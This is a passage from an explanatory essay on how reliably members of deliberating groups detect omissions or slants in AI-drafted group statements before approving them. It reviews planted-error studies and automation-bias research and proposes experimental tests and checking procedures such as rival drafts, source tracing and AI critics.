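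She can do better by examining the content of the objection. Errors in a group statement are easier to confirm and correct than errors in ballots. Each ballot is secret and different, so nobody else can confirm a voter's complaint, and correcting one ballot leaves the others wrong. A group statement is the same for everyone, so a member who sees that the draft omits the condition about bus fares can quote the sentence, show the others what she wrote, and ask whether anyone else set the same condition. The others don't have to take her word for it or find the change themselves. If they agree, one correction fixes the text for all fifty.

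This works only if the convener passes the objection on and members can see one another's opinions. If only the convener sees the objection, she has to decide alone whether it is valid or the member has merely been outvoted.

### Planted errors in peer review

Scientific papers are much harder to check than ballots, and journals ask experts to look for faults in them before publication. In a 1998 trial by Godlee and colleagues, a medical journal added eight weaknesses to a paper it had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names or making reviewers sign their reports made no significant difference.

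*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial at the *BMJ*, in which 607 reviewers were each sent three papers containing nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper. Some then received training, but the averages for the second and third papers were only 2.71 and 3.0. According to ASAPbio, the small benefit of training was no longer visible after six months.

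Reviewers who recommended acceptance or revision had found fewer errors than those who recommended rejection. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection had noticed that patients were not assigned to treatments fairly, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. People who approve a text are therefore more likely to have missed its faults, so their approval is poor evidence that it has none.

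Group members have an easier task than reviewers because they need no expertise to check their own views, but reviewers are at least looking for faults.

Omissions are the hardest errors to find in review. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-drafted legal documents, explains that nothing in a text indicates what is absent from it, so a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. A group member can notice an omission without redoing the work only if the missing part was her own contribution.

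### Professionals who approve AI output

In recent experiments, researchers have planted errors in AI output and given it to people whose job is to judge it. In one, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, half of the design used error-free suggestions and the other half used suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. Physicians offered the flawed advice scored significantly lower for their reasoning. The newsletter AI-Rx reports an average score of 84.9% with error-free advice and 14 percentage points lower with flawed advice.

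*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. An assembly that has approved several good drafts may be similarly unprepared for a bad one.

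In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, which they attributed to either a person or an AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the participants, more than 1,300 teachers, were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score when they thought it came from an AI. This is evidence against expecting members to be more suspicious of a statement because an AI wrote it. The result may not carry over to written statements, though, because a score is a single number and teachers may expect software to be good at those.

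Polishing a text can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Atlassian, reviewers of a workplace proposal were 22% less likely to flag the first of its flaws after an AI had polished it, and 18% less willing to give feedback. Atlassian sells workplace collaboration software, so an independent replication would be welcome. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), novices edited AI-written descriptions of videos for blind viewers, and most left in some subtle errors, such as a description that put a circle around the centre of the wrong part of a neuron.

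Evidence from everyday work is less exact because nobody knows how many errors there were to catch. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) covers 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients. An automated check found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used, and 0.69 in those they discarded. So clinicians tended to reject the worse drafts, but they still used some that contained errors.

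Some omissions, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. The largest such difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two messages.

Residents at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, edited AI-written summaries of hospital stays less than physician-written ones. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review.

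These studies don't show how often participants would catch an alteration in a group statement. Most measure the quality of a professional's final judgment, which can suffer even when the professional has noticed something odd. *From authoring to editing* describes a similar gap in research on AI note-taking in medicine, where published evaluations measure time saved and workload but not whether clinicians catch the AI's errors.

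### A test for group statements

To test sign-off, researchers would collect real opinions from a group, write a faithful statement and several altered versions, and have members approve or reject one of them as they normally would. The table uses the invented congestion-charge statement, which says that the charge would make the buses faster, that some members insist on lower fares, and that the council should consider exempting night-shift workers.

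| Version | Change | Who should object |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | None | Nobody |
| Harmless rewording | "Accept it" becomes "agree to it" | Nobody |
| Selection | The sentence about bus fares disappears | Members who insisted on lower fares |
| Emphasis | The fares move into an "although" clause | The same members |
| Strength | "Should consider exempting" becomes "should exempt" | Members who were unsure about exemptions |
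| Wording | The reason for the charge becomes cleaner air | Members who cared about faster buses |
| Reversal | The statement opposes the charge | Nearly everyone |

The reversal tests whether members read the statement at all. If they catch it but miss the dropped condition, either they didn't notice the omission or they sensed a problem and attributed it to something other than a change in the text. The harmless rewording tests whether they object to clumsy edits even when the meaning hasn't changed.

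Researchers can't assume the AI's draft is faithful, since it may already be slanted. Outsiders who have read all the opinions would have to approve it first. They would then have to judge whether each alteration matters, because a member who ignores a change that no reasonable person would mind hasn't failed to protect the group. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports and meant them all to be clinically significant, but radiologists graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant.

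Alterations should also vary in how obvious they are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses one clean copy and three altered copies of each scientific paper. Each kind of error appears in all three altered copies, once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant form. With enough groups, researchers could rotate alterations among statements in the same way, so that one kind of alteration doesn't seem easy to catch only because it was planted in a statement where any change is easy to spot.

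Software would then assign versions at random. If members respond privately, each person can get a different version, which is the most efficient way to measure how often individuals notice an alteration. To test whether one member's objection spreads to others, everyone in a group must see the same version and hear about each other's objections.

Members should first answer the usual approval question, with no hint that anything is wrong. Researchers should then ask which sentence, if any, misrepresents the group. This second question separates members who spotted the change from those who were vaguely dissatisfied. In the Ann Arbor survey, 12 of the 44 people who mentioned a discrepancy gave no details. Asking members how confident they are in their approval would also be useful. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026) proposes asking this of human-resources and finance professionals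 who review documents containing planted errors.

The faithful version is needed to measure false alarms. Suppose that 20% of members object to an altered statement and 12% object to the faithful one. If the ordinary objections arise independently of the alteration, the share who object because of it is

$$c=\frac{0.20-0.12}{1-0.12}\approx 9\%$$

Without the faithful version, the researchers would have reported a catch rate of 20%. False alarms can be rare. Radiologists in the *RadMatch* experiment logged only three errors in 32 readings of unaltered reports. But they knew clearly what counted as an error, whereas members can reasonably disagree about whether a statement is fair.

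Small tests can easily mislead. If 30 members each read a different altered statement and none objects, it is tempting to conclude that sign-off never works. The highest catch rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-c)^{30}=0.05$$

which gives 9.5%. So zero catches in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate near 10%, at which a group of fifty would almost always produce an objection. About 100 trials without a catch would be needed to bring the upper limit down to 3%.

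Comparing two versions takes more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in objections from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 members per version. If they assign whole groups of five, and reactions within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they would need $1+4\times 0.1=1.4$ times as many, or about 280 members (56 groups) per version. The Habermas Machine experiments were large enough for several such comparisons, so a study of this size is feasible.

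### Deceiving the participants

A test like this deceives people who are trying to help. Bernhard and colleagues had ethics board approval and their participants' signed consent, but the cover story hid the study's purpose. This did little harm because the election was a mock one. Members of a citizens' assembly, however, may have given up several weekends, and some would feel humiliated to learn that they had signed the opposite of what they meant.

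The main argument for deception is that people who expect an alteration look for it. Kortum and colleagues' participants knew that the printout might contain errors and found nearly all of them, while most of the unsuspecting voters in Ann Arbor never compared anything. Leaving sign-off untested is also an ethical problem, because members sign a text assuming they would have noticed if it were wrong.

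People can, however, consent to a study of how groups approve statements without necessarily becoming more vigilant. In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, one group of reviewers didn't know they were taking part in a study, and this had no apparent effect on how many errors they found. Researchers could go further and warn members that some drafts may contain deliberate errors. The catch rate would then apply only to sign-off with such a warning, which is no drawback if the convener intends to give that warning every time.

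The safest place for an unannounced test is a practice deliberation with paid volunteers and no decision at the end. If researchers test a real assembly, they have to restore the true text before anyone votes on, publishes or acts on it. They should tell members about the alteration the same day, because accepted alterations in the Lund experiments were still influencing people's opinions a week later. Members should see the altered sentence beside the original and then have a fresh chance to criticise and approve the statement. Even then, the test may have shifted their views slightly, so researchers should avoid running it on the assembly's most important question.

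Secret tests also let a dishonest convener claim, when a member catches a slanted draft, that the slant was a planted alteration. To rule this out, the researchers could deposit a dated list of every planted alteration with an independent body before the session, and treat any change that isn't on the list as a real error.

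## Procedures that could make people check

How often people catch an error depends heavily on how someone asks for their approval. In the Ann Arbor voting experiment, a written list and a well-timed question raised the share of voters who reported a planted error from 6.6% to 86%. This suggests a fourth view of sign-off, that its value depends on the procedure used to obtain it.

A convener who takes this view has to work out whether members are failing to read the draft, notice a problem, blame the text for it or speak up. If each of these four steps succeeds half the time, a member objects to a steered draft about 6% of the time, and raising noticing from 50% to 90% increases the objection rate only to 11%. If the other three steps succeed 90% of the time, the same improvement raises the objection rate from 36% to 66%. A measure that works well in one procedure may therefore achieve little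 in another.

### Going back to the original choice

A long interview can make people much better at detecting swapped choices. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the Lund photograph experiment with 30 students, each of whom faced three swaps. Two followed the original procedure. In the third, the student left the photograph face down until an interviewer had led them back through the moment of choosing. The student had to picture both faces again and say where they had looked first and what happened next. The interviewer never asked why, because people tend to answer that question with justifications.

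Students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview and 33% without one, but often too late to be useful for sign-off.

| What the student did | After an interview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Objected on seeing the photograph | 8 of 25 | 5 of 48 |
| Clearly identified the swap, but only at the debriefing | 9 of 25 | 4 of 48 |
| Gave weaker signs of detection at the debriefing | 3 of 25 | 7 of 48 |
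| Never detected the swap | 5 of 25 | 32 of 48 |

The rate of immediate objections rose from 10% to 32%, a large improvement. But more than a third of the students who had been through an interview said nothing about the swap until the end, so people who notice more may still need help speaking up.

The interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes, while the ordinary explanations took a minute or less. Some of the gain may come from thinking about the faces for so long rather than from the interviewer's questions. The interviewer also knew about the swap, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked that the questions gave no hints about the faces.

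Interviewing five members like this would take between 1 hour 25 minutes and 3 hours 45 minutes per statement. A convener could try a shorter version in which each member, before seeing the draft, rereads her opinion and marks the point she cares about most. The experiment can't show whether a minute of this would help.

### Instructions, awkward type and timers

Telling people to look for errors takes almost no effort. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, describes an online test of this in which 200 people each saw eight swapped faces. Those who knew nothing about the swaps missed 58% of them, while those asked to detect them still missed 24%.

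If members behaved like this and always approved faithful drafts, an approval would raise the chance that a draft is faithful from 50% to 63% without the instruction, or to 81% with it. The instruction has to give members a task, because general warnings about AI drafts did not change what writers accepted.

Another idea is to make the text harder to read so that people slow down. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, gave 32 students the Moses question in either a clear typeface or a grey, script-like one. In the clear type, 88% answered "two", compared with 53% in the harder type. But the harder type also reduced correct answers to a question that contained no error, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks and pocket knives, from 88% to 53%. Students seem to have become less willing to trust the first answer that came to mind, whether or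 not it was right. A second experiment, with 60 students and a question about Jonah and the whale, gave similar but less clear results.

One small study has replicated the Moses result. *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) found that hard-to-read type lowered the error rate from 92% to 69% among 51 people. A more famous claim is that such type also helps people solve counterintuitive maths problems, but that benefit disappeared when researchers pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it. Even if the effect on the Moses question is real, a convener should not use hard-to-read type at sign-off, because it would make reading hardest for people who already struggle to read.

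Another instruction asks people to consider the opposite. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, people judged studies of the death penalty more evenly when they were asked to consider how they would have rated the same study if its results had gone the other way. Telling them to be unbiased did not help. In a group, a member who supports a congestion charge could ask whether she would still sign if the draft had dropped her side's main condition instead of her opponents'. Unlike most measures, this might prompt objections from members whom the draft favors. She can answer only if she knows what her opponents' conditions were.

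Comprehension questions and timers mainly encourage people to read the draft. A timer can disable the "approve" button for 51 seconds, long enough for a slow reader to finish a 150-word statement, but it can't make anyone read. A comprehension question is harder to ignore, but a member can correctly answer that the draft exempts night-shift workers without noticing that it omits her point about bus fares. Asking her whether the draft still makes support depend on lower fares would be a better test. Whoever chooses the questions also decides which distortions people look for, so the questions should be based on the members' own opinions.

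### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Designers of AI tools sometimes withhold the AI's answer until the user has committed to their own. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) tested this on 130 people in the United Kingdom with two brain teasers that tempt people into a wrong first answer. People without AI help got 33% right, and people who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49% right. Those who first had a chance to answer alone, which nearly all took, got 67% right after consulting ChatGPT.

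This result is less encouraging for sign-off than it looks, because ChatGPT's advice was always correct. People who had answered first asked ChatGPT roughly twice as many of the prepared questions (1.33 per person against 0.63), so they may have done better because they took more advice. That would have hurt them if the advice had been wrong.

These procedures have had mixed results when the AI can mislead. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to an answer first, or withholding information from them, has reduced uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. But three similar measures failed among 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly among participants who don't much enjoy demanding thought.

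*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested reflection exercises on a task closer to sign-off. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. After giving a first opinion on whether the work was ready, some participants only pressed a "Proceed" button. Others had to identify an assumption behind the plan, imagine what would happen if its most important step failed or changed, or do both.

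None of the exercises significantly reduced the acceptance of faulty work compared with the plain button. Ghosh and colleagues recommend looking for assumptions, because people who did so accepted significantly less faulty work than those who imagined alternatives. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than pressing the button, so the evidence for this recommendation is weak. Participants considered imagining alternatives more helpful, but those who did it accepted the most faulty work. A convener therefore can't choose a checking procedure by asking members which one helped them.

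Members of a Habermas Machine group already write their opinions before they see a draft, but in 65 words they rarely say which parts they would insist on. A stricter procedure would ask each member to complete the sentence "I would not sign a statement that leaves out ..." Her answer would later appear beside the draft, giving her a short list to check it against, much like the one the voters in Ann Arbor had. This should help with dropped conditions more than with changes of emphasis, since hardly anyone would think to rule out a draft that moves bus fares into an "although" clause.

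### Tracing a claim to its sources

A member needs to know what the others wrote to tell whether they outvoted her. Seeing her own words beside the draft isn't enough.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a way for participants to trace and contest how a statement represents them. Software would split the statement into clauses and score how closely each one resembles each participant's contribution. It would then remove a contribution and regenerate the clause. If the clause changed, the contribution had probably influenced it. Participants could look up which contributions influenced a clause and which clauses their own contribution influenced.

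The second kind of search is more important for catching omissions. Links attached to a draft's sentences can't show that a sentence is missing, but a member who finds that her paragraph influenced nothing in the draft has a good reason to object.

The paper illustrates the procedure with an imaginary deliberation on transport among 200 people, 12 of whom want better access for disabled passengers. The draft mentions only "inclusive design". Their best similarity score is 0.52, below the suggested warning level of 0.7, and one of them complains that the clause omits wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The system offers three new wordings and she picks one.

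Similarity scores may be less helpful when the group statement drops a participant's condition. "We support the charge" is quite similar to "I support the charge if fares fall", so the software might well match the two and report no problem. The proposed rules also leave small minorities unprotected if the system rejects their complaint, because participants can force a reconsideration only if enough of them demand it, for example 20%. In the paper's illustration, that would take 40 people, and the group that wants better access has 12.

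Nobody had tried this design when the paper appeared. Research on AI explanations suggests it might work only if checking takes less effort than doing the task unaided. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only under that condition. At an average reading speed, one linked opinion takes 16 seconds to read and all five take 81, so accurate links would make checking considerably easier. The links would also show who wrote each opinion, or allow people to guess, which the paper warns could make members less candid.

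### Marked changes, clause votes and rival drafts

Word processors can mark every difference between two versions of a text. If a revised statement changed "some of us" to "a few of us", the mark would draw attention to a kind of substitution that people tend to overlook. But the marks show only how the revision differs from the previous draft. If the first draft already lacked the condition about fares, nothing would be marked there, and members might take the unmarked text as settled.

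Clause-by-clause approval makes members consider every clause and lets them say exactly where they disagree. Members may also find it easier to reject one clause than to refuse to sign the whole statement. However, this procedure produces more unfounded objections. If each of five members wrongly objects to 2% of the clauses they see, a six-clause statement has a 45% chance of drawing at least one unfounded objection, compared with 10% for a single vote on the whole text with the same error rate.

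Majorities can also approve every clause of a statement when most members reject what the clauses together imply. Suppose a draft for three members claims that the charge would pay for lower fares, and that if so, the city should introduce it. Ann accepts both claims, Ben only the first and Carla only the second. Each claim gets two votes out of three, and together they imply that the city should introduce the charge. But only Ann accepts both, so Ben and Carla may well reject that conclusion. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Because of it, the group still needs to vote on the whole statement after voting on its parts.

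Rival drafts can expose an omission, because a member who reads about bus fares in one draft may notice that the other doesn't mention them. This works only if the drafts differ in substance. One way to make them differ is to select them by different rules. Tessler and colleagues mention that the Habermas Machine's predecessor could aim for the highest average agreement or for the agreement of the most dissatisfied member. With five members and a seven-point scale, the rules might favour these two drafts:

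| | Predicted ratings | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Draft B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |

Seeing both would show the four contented members what their preferred wording costs the fifth. It would also double the reading.

### AI critics and corrected predictions

Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI could help people check what another AI has written. They cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. Such an AI could compare a group statement with every opinion members submitted, even if there were 1,000, and show them, for example, that four people mentioned fares but the draft doesn't.

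Members would still have to judge the critic's complaints. If one draft in ten is steered, and the critic flags 80% of steered drafts and 20% of faithful ones, only 31% of its warnings will concern a steered draft, and people might soon start to ignore them. The critic's silence could be just as harmful. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who believe AI statements are neutral may examine them less critically. A second AI that raises no objection could strengthen this belief, particularly if it misses the same problems as the first.

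Tessler and colleagues also propose showing members how the system expects them to rank the drafts, so that they can correct it. When the system is unsure, it could ask a question instead. Members' input would fix errors before they affected the choice of draft, and might save members from finding them in the text later. However, a list headed "your predicted preferences" is rather like the falsified forms in the voter survey, and members might accept a wrong prediction and even find reasons for it. It would be safer to have members rank two or three short sample statements before showing them the prediction.

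### Merging the statements of small groups

Nobody can be expected to check a statement against 1,000 opinions, so Tessler and colleagues propose dividing the work. One hundred groups of ten people would each agree on a statement. The mediator would merge these statements in batches of ten, and then merge the ten results into one. Members could inspect the statements at every level. At the first level, each person would have ten opinions, about 650 words in total, to compare with the draft.

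The division makes each check manageable, but a distortion can enter at any of the three mergers. If a condition has an 80% chance of surviving each merger, it has a 51% chance of reaching the final text. Thinly spread views are at particular risk. Suppose one person at every table insists on lower fares, and each table's statement leaves out conditions set by only one member. The condition disappears at the first level, although 100 people share it. Tessler and colleagues present the scheme as a promising idea that needs testing, and a test should include a minority of this kind. A separate count of the conditions in the original opinions would help to catch such losses.

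### What checking costs and who pays

The times below are for one member and one draft of 150 words. Reading times are based on an average speed of 240 words a minute.

| Measure | Step it mainly helps | Basis | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided interview | Noticing | Experiment with photographs | 17 to 45 minutes |
| Instruction to look for errors | Noticing | Experiment with photographs | A few seconds, plus the search |
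| Own opinion beside the draft | Noticing | Inference from reading and memory experiments | 16 seconds |
| All five opinions beside the draft | Blaming the text | Inference | 81 seconds |
| Rival draft | Noticing an omission | Inference | 38 seconds |
| Links to sources | Blaming the text | Proposal | 16 seconds for each opinion opened |

Most of these times are short, but they add up. If an assembly has 30 recommendations to approve and members compare each one with five opinions, an average reader needs 59 minutes, a fast reader 48 and a slow reader 81. If the convener allows an hour, slow readers will get through about 22 of the 30. They will also be tired by then, and people tend to agree when they are tired.

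More demanding procedures may therefore catch more errors while giving confident readers more influence over the text. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* acknowledges that people with more time and digital skill may dominate when statements are challenged. It proposes letting members of under-represented groups challenge more clauses. Each of the 12 people in the transport illustration would get nearly five challenges instead of three, but the extra challenges would be little help to someone who can't find the problem.

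The same paper suggests that a random panel review the statement before everyone votes. A panel would save most people a lot of work, but it could easily miss errors that affect only a few. If ten of the 200 participants served on the panel, there would be a 53% chance that it included none of the 12 who wanted better access.

A convener could save more effort by giving each member less to check. For example, a member who had written that fares must fall would see the one or two sentences about fares, or a notice that there were none, and would have to say whether the statement still included her condition. A facilitator could read the question aloud to anyone who wanted it. Software would have to pick the right sentences, and members would still need to see the whole statement to judge its emphasis. But slow readers would at least spend their limited time on the part they are best able to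 check.
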